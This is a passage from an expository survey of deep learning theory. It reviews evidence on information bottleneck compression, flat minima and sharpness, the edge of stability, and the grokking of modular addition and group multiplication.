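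Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that the layers of a deep network approach this ideal. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured what happens during training. Their network learned to assign a yes-or-no label to each of the 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary inputs. Its successive layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Most neurons used the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. To estimate mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's activation fell into for each pattern. They repeated the experiment from 50 random starting points.

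Training seemed to have two phases. For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label (the fitting phase). Then, over thousands more passes, they slowly lost information about the input (the compression phase). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Once the error is low, the differences between batches are much larger than the average gradient, and the weights start to move randomly. They argued that this random movement leaves each layer with as little information about the input as a low error allows, and they believed that compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit.

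They did say that someone should check the finding on larger problems, and one of their results already didn't fit well with the idea that compression explains generalisation. When they trained the network on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed the resulting overfitting largely to compression.

### Three predictions that failed

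If the theory is right in general, compression should also appear in networks with other activation functions and disappear when training involves no randomness. Networks that compress should also generalise better than networks that don't. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested all three predictions in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018) and found that none held in general.

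Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the compression phase using the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more popular function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still generalised well. They found the same contrast in larger networks that classified handwritten digits, using a different way of estimating mutual information.

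Calculating every step from the whole training set removed the randomness from the updates, but the tanh networks still compressed about as much as before. The shift from steady to noisy gradients, which was supposed to start the compression, also occurred in networks that never compressed.

Compression and generalisation each occurred without the other. Linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation function, did not compress, whether they generalised well or overfitted badly. A tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns compressed substantially but still overfitted. The general theory had made real predictions, and these results showed that they were wrong. A weaker claim, that compression helps some networks, would explain little without a way to tell which ones.

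### Why the answer depends on the bins

The bins mostly explain the tanh result. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. Because tanh always increases, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations in a layer. The activations therefore identify the input, and the true I(X;T) in the original experiment should have stayed at 12 bits throughout training. For continuous inputs it is infinite, and in either case it cannot fall during training.

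Binning produces a number that can fall. Imagine one tanh neuron with eight equally likely inputs (±1, ±3, ±5 and ±7) and eight equal bins between −1 and 1. The neuron multiplies its input by a weight, which grows during training from 0.15 to 1:

| Input | ±1 | ±3 | ±5 | ±7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output when the weight is 0.15 | ±0.15 | ±0.42 | ±0.64 | ±0.78 |
| Output when the weight is 1 | ±0.76 | ±0.995 | ±0.99991 | ±0.999998 |

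At first, each of the eight outputs has its own bin, so the estimate is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. After the weight grows, the neuron saturates, so its outputs lie closer to the two ends of its range. Four fall in the lowest bin and four in the highest, and the estimate drops to 1 bit. But the eight outputs still differ, and the next layer receives their unbinned values, so the network could still distinguish all eight inputs. With sixteen bins instead of eight, the two outputs of ±0.76 would each have their own bin, and the estimate for the same neuron would be about 1.8 bits.

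A ReLU neuron, by contrast, destroys information because it turns every negative input into zero. But as its weight grows, its positive outputs spread over more fixed-width bins, so the estimated information goes up.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, repeated the original experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins and got very different results for the same networks. With 30 bins, some layers of the ReLU network seemed to carry more information about the label than the layers that fed them, which is impossible.

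One can defend binning as a rough test of how well a representation would withstand noise, which might matter for generalisation. But as Saxe and colleagues point out, neither the bins nor the noise is part of the network. They also describe linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalise identically, but have different amounts of measured information. For example, halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next leaves a linear network's output unchanged, but the activations between the two layers fall into fewer bins.

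So for tanh networks, "the layers compress the input" mostly redescribes saturation. Anyone who knows the activations and the bin width can calculate the falling curve without knowing whether the network generalises.

### The defence, and better measurements

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the public review site for the paper by Saxe and colleagues. They said their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases, as Lorenzen and colleagues recount. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase with ReLU. Noshad and colleagues (2019) did find compression in ReLU networks, using an estimator based on hashing. Chelombiev and colleagues (2019), who adapted the bins to the activations, found it from some random starting points but not on average.

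Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed 20 sets of experiments. Six had found compression, five had not and nine had mixed results. Geiger argues that different estimators measure different things, so many of these results don't contradict each other. This weakens some of the criticism of the theory but doesn't help the theory much. If nobody has agreed in advance which estimator to use, and defenders can blame the estimator whenever compression fails to appear, no result can count against the theory.

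A better approach is to study networks in which mutual information is finite and can change. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) added random noise to the output of every hidden neuron, both during and after training. With a little noise, networks that classified handwritten digits made about 50 errors on the validation set, about as many as without it. Noise makes nearby activations hard to tell apart, so I(X;T) depends on how far apart the network places its inputs. I(X;T) fell in some networks and not in others, but it always tracked how tightly inputs of the same class clustered. Goldfeld and colleagues found similar clusters in ordinary deterministic networks, and showed that the binned estimate measures clustering there too.

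This turns the theory into a more modest, geometric account. Clustering is a real change in the activations, and researchers can measure it without referring to information. But clustering doesn't explain generalisation by itself, since Geiger notes that one of the noisy networks classified its inputs very well without clustering them.

Lorenzen and colleagues built the binning into the network by rounding activations to 8 bits during training, so that each neuron could take at most 256 values and the next layer received only the rounded value. This let them calculate I(X;T) exactly on the original task, using all 4,096 patterns. The output layer compressed in both the tanh and the ReLU networks. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. So the original finding was not purely an artefact of measurement, but Saxe and colleagues were right that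 it depends on the activation function.

They also trained ReLU networks on handwritten digits. A network with a layer of only two neurons showed small compression phases and reached about 90% accuracy. Wider networks reached more than 95%, and their measured information stayed at its maximum. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, object that such estimates are unreliable because a layer of eight 8-bit neurons has about 10¹⁹ possible states, too many for any data set to cover. The objection is fair for the digit results but not for the original task, where the 4,096 patterns include every possible input.

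### Work since 2025

Nothnagel and Geiger avoided the problem by studying layers of about ten neurons that can each output only 0 or 1. They trained 375 such networks on four data sets. Information about the input usually ended at least 25% below its peak, although in the examples they plot, the peak came at the very start of training, before any fitting phase. They then compared networks of the same design with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The networks that kept more information were significantly more accurate in 12 of 19 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four, while three showed no clear relation. On Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own task, the networks that kept more information were more accurate for all four layers, though two of these layers were too wide for reliable estimates. A layer can lose information by dropping irrelevant details or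 by dropping what the task needs, and I(X;T) does not distinguish the two.

Saxe and colleagues had made that distinction in a linear network with 30 inputs that mattered and 70 that were noise. Information about the noise inputs eventually fell while total information about the input rose, and this happened during fitting rather than in a later phase. The intuition that a network should ignore irrelevant inputs therefore still holds, but the two phases that were supposed to produce this behaviour are not needed.

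Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that the theory's standard measure showed compression with only one of five activation functions, tanh. They replaced it with a measure based on synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination, and found compression with all five. In Lakatos's terms, this result only accommodates the known failure, because they designed the new measure to repair it. In a related result, a separate measure of synergy had a correlation of −0.79 with the gap between training and test performance across image classifiers of eight depths, which is more of a test.

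*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious revival of the idea, and it concerns language models. It followed the open model OLMo2 through training and found that information expanded and then slowly compressed in the versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The 1-billion version expanded but did not compress properly. Across 47 models, the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), calculated from ordinary web text, had a correlation of 0.52 with scores on six benchmarks. This comparison could well have failed, since the web text was unrelated to the benchmarks. But the method is a softened form of binning, so it also reflects the geometry of the activations, and benchmark scores measure general ability, not just the gap between old and new data. Showing that compression causes the higher scores would require changing how much a model compresses and checking whether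 its scores change accordingly.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that compressed activations are enough for generalisation. A network could memorise the label of every training example and pass on only that label. Its layers would look perfectly compressed on the training set, but it could still fail on all other inputs. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain that the original criterion misses this because it treats the map from inputs to activations as fixed, even though training has fitted that map to the data. Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) proved an upper bound on the generalisation error by adding a term for how much the map depends on the training set.

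Yang and colleagues apply the idea of compression to the network's weights instead of its activations, and show that the length of the shortest code for the weights limits how large a closely related term can be. For a practical measure, they train a network on successively larger parts of the data and use it each time to predict the labels of the next part. They add up the bits needed to correct these predictions and subtract the bits that the final network would need for the same labels. On two standard image datasets, the result correlated with the generalisation gap at 0.9 or higher. That is impressive but perhaps not very surprising, because each part of the data is new to the network that predicts its labels, so the measure is itself partly a test of generalisation.

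## Flat minima: does the curvature of the loss explain generalisation?

The information bottleneck theory explains generalisation by a network's activations, whereas an older idea focuses on the weights. According to this idea, a trained network will do well on new data if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss. As with compression, much depends on how researchers measure this flatness.

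### The loss as a surface

For a fixed set of training data, the loss depends only on the weights. If a network had just two weights, one could draw the loss as a landscape, with the weights as coordinates and the loss as height. Training moves downhill until it reaches a minimum. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low for some distance around it, and sharp if the loss rises steeply nearby.

With a single weight w and a loss of ½aw², the curvature is the second derivative, a. With more weights, the curvature depends on the direction. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue. Moving the weights a small distance d from the minimum in the direction of greatest curvature raises the loss by about ½ × sharpness × d².

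Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalise better. At a flat minimum, the weights can be rounded coarsely without raising the loss much, so they take fewer bits to describe, and statistical models with shorter descriptions tend to generalise better. A more visual argument is that new data give a slightly different loss surface from the training data. If the surface shifts a little sideways, the loss at the bottom of a wide valley hardly changes, but in a narrow valley it rises sharply. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the explanation also needs a second assumption, that gradient descent tends to end up in flat minima because they take up more room. It adds that neither assumption explains why deep learning needs so much data.

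### The evidence from large batches

Stochastic gradient descent usually uses small batches of examples. Larger batches make better use of parallel hardware, but practitioners had noticed that they often lead to worse results on test data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues proposed in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) that large batches lead to sharp minima. They trained six networks on images or speech, with batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set, and repeated each experiment five times. They measured sharpness by searching a tiny box around the final weights for the point with the highest loss.

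The six large-batch networks fitted the training data about as well as the small-batch ones, but their test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower. Their minima were also roughly 9 to 220 times sharper. A deep network trained on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, reached 63.1% test accuracy with small batches and 57.8% with large ones, and the sharpness scores were 13 and 422. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima, so the weights settle only in flat ones.

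In these experiments, batch size could have affected sharpness and accuracy separately. The two effects also differed in relative size across networks. For a network that classified handwritten digits, large batches made the minimum about 170 times sharper but lowered test accuracy by only 0.2 points. For a shallower CIFAR-100 network, they made it only 9 times sharper but lowered test accuracy by 3.1 points. This comparison is rough, because each network has its own loss surface. Keskar and colleagues also tried remedies such as training on altered copies of the images, which narrowed the accuracy gap even though the minima remained relatively sharp.

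*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) offered a different explanation. Larger batches mean fewer weight updates in each pass through the data. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), this shortage of updates causes the drop in accuracy, and adjusting the number of updates can eliminate that drop.

### The same function at two different sharpnesses

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection. Take a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and train it to output 1 when the input is 1. The loss is

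L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2.

Every point where w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum with zero loss, so the minima form a long curved valley. At these points, the Hessian is

[ w₂²  1 ]
[ 1  w₁² ]

Its eigenvalues are 0 along the valley and w₁² + w₂² across it. The sharpness is therefore 2 at (1, 1), 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01). But all three networks multiply any input by 1, so they generalise identically.

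The same rescaling works in real networks with ReLU neurons, where scaling one layer up and the next down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues proved that, starting from any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, this can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. So if one minimum generalises better than another, it can be rescaled until it is the sharper of the two, and it will still generalise better because it computes the same function. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't help, because in these networks that volume is infinite for every nontrivial minimum.

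The objection shows that sharpness, measured in this way, can't be what makes a function generalise, because it isn't a property of the function. It doesn't show that training ever reaches the artificially sharp points. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima standard training finds, those that generalise well tend to be flatter, so sharpness could still be a useful sign of something else.

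### Measures that ignore rescaling

One reply is to scale each change to a weight by the weight's size. In the example, adding 0.01 to both weights raises the loss to 0.0002 at (1, 1) but to 0.0051 at (10, 0.1), about 25 times as much. Increasing both weights by 1% instead multiplies their product by 1.0201, so the loss rises to 0.0002 at both points. Researchers call measures of this kind adaptive sharpness.

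Many measures of flatness are now unaffected by rescaling. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), for example, measures distance by how much the network's predictions change instead of how far the weights move. Such measures avoid the mathematical objection, but *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes another, notes that existing ones differ in how well they track generalisation. A researcher who tries several and reports the one that fits best is only accommodating the data, not predicting it.

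### Testing the correlation on thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large comparison of generalisation measures. They chose three values for each of seven training settings, including batch size, learning rate (the size of each step) and depth. They then trained a network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Repeats and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training when the loss reached a fixed low value, so that differences in fit to the training data would not reveal which networks generalised better.

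They then ranked the networks by each of more than 40 measures and compared each ranking with the ranking by the gap between training and test accuracy. They scored each comparison with Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is the share of pairs of networks that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Measures based on sharpness did best. The leading one, which scales changes in the weights to the weights' size, had a τ of 0.48, so it put about 74% of pairs in the right order. A well-known theoretical bound based on the size of the weight matrices had a τ of −0.54, so it put most pairs in the wrong order.

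A τ of 0.48 is not much higher than the 0.36 that Jiang and colleagues calculated for a measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one of seven settings, and averaged the results across the settings. On this test the depth-only measure fell to 0.11, but the leading sharpness measure scored 0.52. That was slightly better than ranking the networks by their true accuracy gaps with random errors of about two percentage points added.

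Some failures don't show in the average. The leading measure scored 0.76 when only the learning rate varied, but 0.15 when only dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) varied. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting, so none of them qualifies as a law of generalisation.

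Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more modern networks. Some were vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. Others were versions of BERT and of CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of images, that had been fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task). The researchers measured the correlation τ between sharpness and test error, which should be positive if flatter minima generalise better.

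| Networks | What varied | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection | Regularisation, image alterations, learning rate | Near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP models: the original and 71 fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length of training and other settings | No useful link on ImageNet; negative on unfamiliar kinds of image |
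| 50 BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, an older image design | Learning rate, image alterations, a method that seeks flatness | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | The same | No strong positive link; −0.68 with one measure |

The BERT result is informative because the models' performance varied widely. Their error rates on one set of deliberately misleading sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness explained almost none of that variation. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested the weaker claim that the very flattest models generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too, and found that it failed.

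The two studies don't contradict each other outright. Jiang and colleagues included networks of different depths and widths, while Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only networks with the same loss surface. Among their convolutional networks, sharpness correlated strongly with test error within groups trained with the same image alterations, but the correlation broke down when they combined the groups.

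They also found a plausible reason, which is that sharpness reflects the learning rate, and a higher learning rate can improve or worsen generalisation. Higher learning rates tend to produce flatter minima. In convolutional networks trained from scratch, they often improve generalisation too, so flatter models tend to generalise better. But when CLIP is fine-tuned, a high learning rate damages features that the model had already learned from a much larger data set, and the flatter models do worse on unfamiliar images such as sketches.

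The best measure also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a simple linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With one choice of scaling, average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' sizes, which is a good guide when only a few inputs matter. Worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the size of the largest coefficient, which suits tasks where many inputs matter about equally. On a task where only a few inputs mattered, the right measure reached a τ of about 0.8, but choosing it required knowing that about the data.

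More recent work has moved away from the general claim. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained networks to separate two classes of artificial data. When the task required a tighter boundary between the classes, sharpness could rise even though the networks still generalised perfectly. Some functions need sharper minima than others. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025) defend a different measure, a "soft rank" of the Hessian, which is roughly a count of the directions with appreciable curvature. They show that it captures the expected generalisation gap for large data sets under certain conditions, including that the network's confidence matches its accuracy. Others can therefore check whether a network meets these conditions and whether the prediction then holds.

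### Does flattening a minimum improve the network?

A correlation, however strong, leaves open whether making a minimum flatter would improve generalisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, seems to test this directly. At each step, it first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and uses that gradient to update them. In effect, it tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ instead of the loss at a single point:

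minimise over w: max L(w + ε), for all changes ε no longer than ρ.

SAM often improves accuracy, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that it seems to help vision transformers in particular. This is good evidence that the procedure is useful but weaker evidence that flatness is the reason, because SAM changes the whole course of training and may change what the network learns in other ways. Jiang and colleagues had warned about experiments like this, which penalise a measure during training. If the penalty fails to improve generalisation, ordinary training may already have been keeping the measure low, or the penalty may have made the loss harder to minimise. SAM's designers did use the flat-minima idea to arrive at a method that works, which is some evidence for the idea, though a false theory can also suggest a good method.

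A more direct experiment pushed networks away from flat minima. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Ting Han and colleagues of tasks on which networks generalise only long after they have memorised the training data. Flatness, measured in a way that rescaling does not affect, and a tight clustering of each class's activations both appeared at around the time the networks began to generalise. Penalising flatness made the networks generalise much later, while interfering with the clustering had no such effect.

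This experiment is the best causal evidence for flat minima so far, because it compared flatness with neural collapse, a rival explanation that the correlation supported equally well. Han and colleagues titled their paper *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, but the penalty only delayed generalisation, which is weaker evidence of necessity than preventing it would be. The penalty might also have slowed the learning of a general solution for a reason other than its effect on flatness.

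The assumption that stochastic gradient descent finds flat minima also has exceptions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve exactly, with minima of widely varying sharpness. In this model, gradient descent tends towards minima where its random fluctuations are smallest, which need not be the flattest. The final sharpness can depend on how the label noise is distributed. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review from November, concludes that research on training supports the flat-minima account on balance, but accepts that some kinds of label noise can reverse the preference for flat minima.

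### A claim about curvature that gives numbers

Curvature also features in a much more precise claim, which concerns how training proceeds and not how well the network generalises. Suppose the loss is ½aw² and gradient descent takes steps of size η. The gradient is aw, so each step gives

new w = w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w.

The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature a must be less than 2/η. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w overshoots the minimum but gets closer to it. At 250, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w overshoots and moves further away with each step.

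In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks of three designs on CIFAR-10, computing each step from the whole training set. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* recounts that the sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η, where η is the step size, then hovered at or just above that value. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. The claim is easy to test, because halving the step size from 0.01 to 0.005 should move the plateau from 200 to 400. When they varied the step size, the plateau moved as the formula predicts.

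On an exactly quadratic loss, training would diverge once the curvature passed the limit. Alex Damian and colleagues explained that real training avoids this because the curvature of real loss surfaces varies. As the weights swing across a steep valley, the swings push them towards less steep regions.

The two-weight example shows the same effect. With η = 0.025 the limit is 80, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). If it starts close to (10, 0.1), the weights swing more and more widely across the valley, drift along it and come to rest where the sharpness is below 80. The final network still multiplies its input by 1, so the step size has made the minimum flatter without improving the network.

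*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) turns this into a prediction about the whole of training. It replaces the jagged path of the weights with a smooth average path, the central flow, which moves downhill on the loss but is also subject to a penalty on curvature. The equations give the form and strength of the penalty. In experiments, central flows accurately predicted the long-run paths of real networks' weights. The calculations require so much computation that they are feasible only for small networks on small data sets. The predictions also become less accurate as the step size grows, and may fail for networks with ReLU neurons.

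*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), which Cohen co-wrote, presents such results as an example for the field to follow. It proposes a "learning mechanics" that would be to neural networks what physics is to the material world. Such a theory should make unambiguous quantitative claims that simple, repeatable experiments can check, and should state where it stops working. The paper compares the edge of stability to early laws of physics such as Kepler's and Boyle's, which described regularities that people explained later.

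By this standard, "flat minima generalise" is not yet a theory, because it doesn't specify a measure of flatness, the networks it covers or how much a given change in flatness should improve accuracy. The edge of stability specifies a number for each step size, and central flows have a list of conditions under which they lose accuracy. But researchers who demand precise predictions can drift towards quantities that are easy to predict and away from their original question. Full-batch training is rare in practice, and the equivalent theory for small random batches exists only in special cases. The paper lists as unsolved why sharpness rises in realistic networks and why holding it down sometimes improves generalisation.

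## Grokking: why a network generalises long after it has memorised

Compression and flatness are meant to explain why trained networks do well on new data. Some small networks generalise so long after fitting the training set that researchers can study the two processes separately. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. They trained small transformers on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The networks soon got every training example right but failed on the test examples. Much later in training, their test accuracy rose sharply.

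Grokking raises two questions that are easy to confuse: what the network computes once it generalises, and why it takes so long to generalise. Explaining the delay requires separate evidence, because a complete account of the final algorithm would be equally true of a network that had learned it immediately.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, answered the first question for a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The network receives two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 112, and must output the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and generalised after about 10,000 passes through them. Nanda and colleagues found that it adds numbers by adding angles:

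1. The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, it represents a by cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), where p is the modulus, and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply and combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. They use the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which peaks at 1 when c is correct.
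4. It adds up the results for several frequencies to get a score for each answer, and the highest score wins.

Take p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, so the correct answer is 2. With k = 1, each number is 72° further round the circle than the last, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Together they make 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the position of 2. The scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
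|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The second frequency raises the correct answer's lead over the next-highest answer from 0.69 to 2.5, because the two waves are both high only at the correct answer. The larger lead matters more with p = 113, where a single frequency would give the next-highest answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer.

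The trained network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the five cosines, with one fitted weight for each, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, which number about 1.4 million. To test whether the network depends on these frequencies, Nanda and colleagues rewrote its scores as a sum of waves (a Fourier transform) and removed some of the waves. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. They also removed directions from the neurons' activations. Keeping only the ten directions for the sines and cosines of the key frequencies halved the loss, but removing just those ten raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

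Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by inspecting the network, so naming them was not a prediction. But that inspection did not guarantee that everything else in the scores could be removed without hurting performance, let alone that removing it would help. They also found broadly the same algorithm with other moduli, numbers of layers and amounts of training data.

### Following the algorithm during training

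Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They used two main progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to rely on the general algorithm instead of on memorised answers.

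In the main network, excluded loss fell together with training loss for the first 1,400 passes, as the network memorised the examples. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although training and test loss barely moved. Test accuracy jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network shed what it had memorised. The general algorithm had therefore been developing for thousands of passes before it showed in the test results. This counts against the idea that training moves at random among solutions that fit the data until it finds one that generalises.

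The measures work only in hindsight, because computing them requires knowing which frequencies the network will end up using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump to generalisation will come.

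### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention, which gives every position the same weight. Both placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy, but the network with fixed attention used a different algorithm from the Clock.

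The Clock needs to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, and attention makes this possible. The alternative, which Zhong and colleagues called the Pizza, averages the two points on the circle and works out which slice of the disc the average falls in. For this it needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. Its score for each answer is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

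The first factor shrinks the Pizza's scores when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then close to the centre. The second factor is the Clock's score. With p = 5 and k = 1, the Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31.

The two accounts therefore predict different scores even when the networks give identical answers. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. They then trained many networks with attention set between fixed and ordinary. Networks with more attention tended to use the Clock, though wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task clearly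 represented numbers as circles, and the share was about 6 to 12% among networks with two to four layers.

A circle in the activations is therefore weak evidence for any particular algorithm, and so are the helices that researchers have found for numbers in language models. Nanda and colleagues were right about their network, but it would be false to say that transformers in general add by the Clock algorithm.

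### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition belongs to a family of tasks in which a network must combine two operations into one. In modular addition, the operations are rotations. In another task, they are the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Doing one reordering after another always has the same effect as some single reordering. Mathematicians call a set of reversible operations like this a group, and this one is S₅. A network trained on S₅ receives two reorderings and must name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

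Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all such tasks with a generalised Clock. Each operation can be represented by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. For modular addition, this method reduces to the Clock.

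In the main S₅ network, scores built from two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the real scores. Ablating the directions in the neurons that carried the larger family's product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Networks trained from different random starting points used different families, so even on this account we can't infer one network's circuit from another's.

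Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found that nearly every neuron sorts reorderings into a few subsets called cosets, such as all those that put object 1 in position 5. A typical neuron receives one number from each input, and the two numbers cancel if the combined reordering belongs to a particular subset, so if the neuron fires, the answer is not in that subset. Enough such neurons identify the answer by elimination. The researchers found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

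Stander and colleagues tested this by intervening on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of both numbers left accuracy at 100%, but reversing only one reduced it to 0%, as expected if the numbers have to cancel. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should help because a neuron would then respond to any failure to cancel, whether positive or negative. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argued that the matrix account did not predict this, and that most of the evidence for that account also fitted their own.

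These interventions gave the coset account only weak support, although they appear to test the kind of novel predictions that a good explanation should make. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on a null model, a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction.

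Wu and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which is to turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network is accurate. The proof must also take less computation than running the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs, since anyone can establish the accuracy that way without understanding anything. Their method has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
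2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a minimum for the lead that the idealised network gives the correct answer.
3. Calculate a maximum for how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in a way that reduces this lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the difference. The real network must get all of these right.

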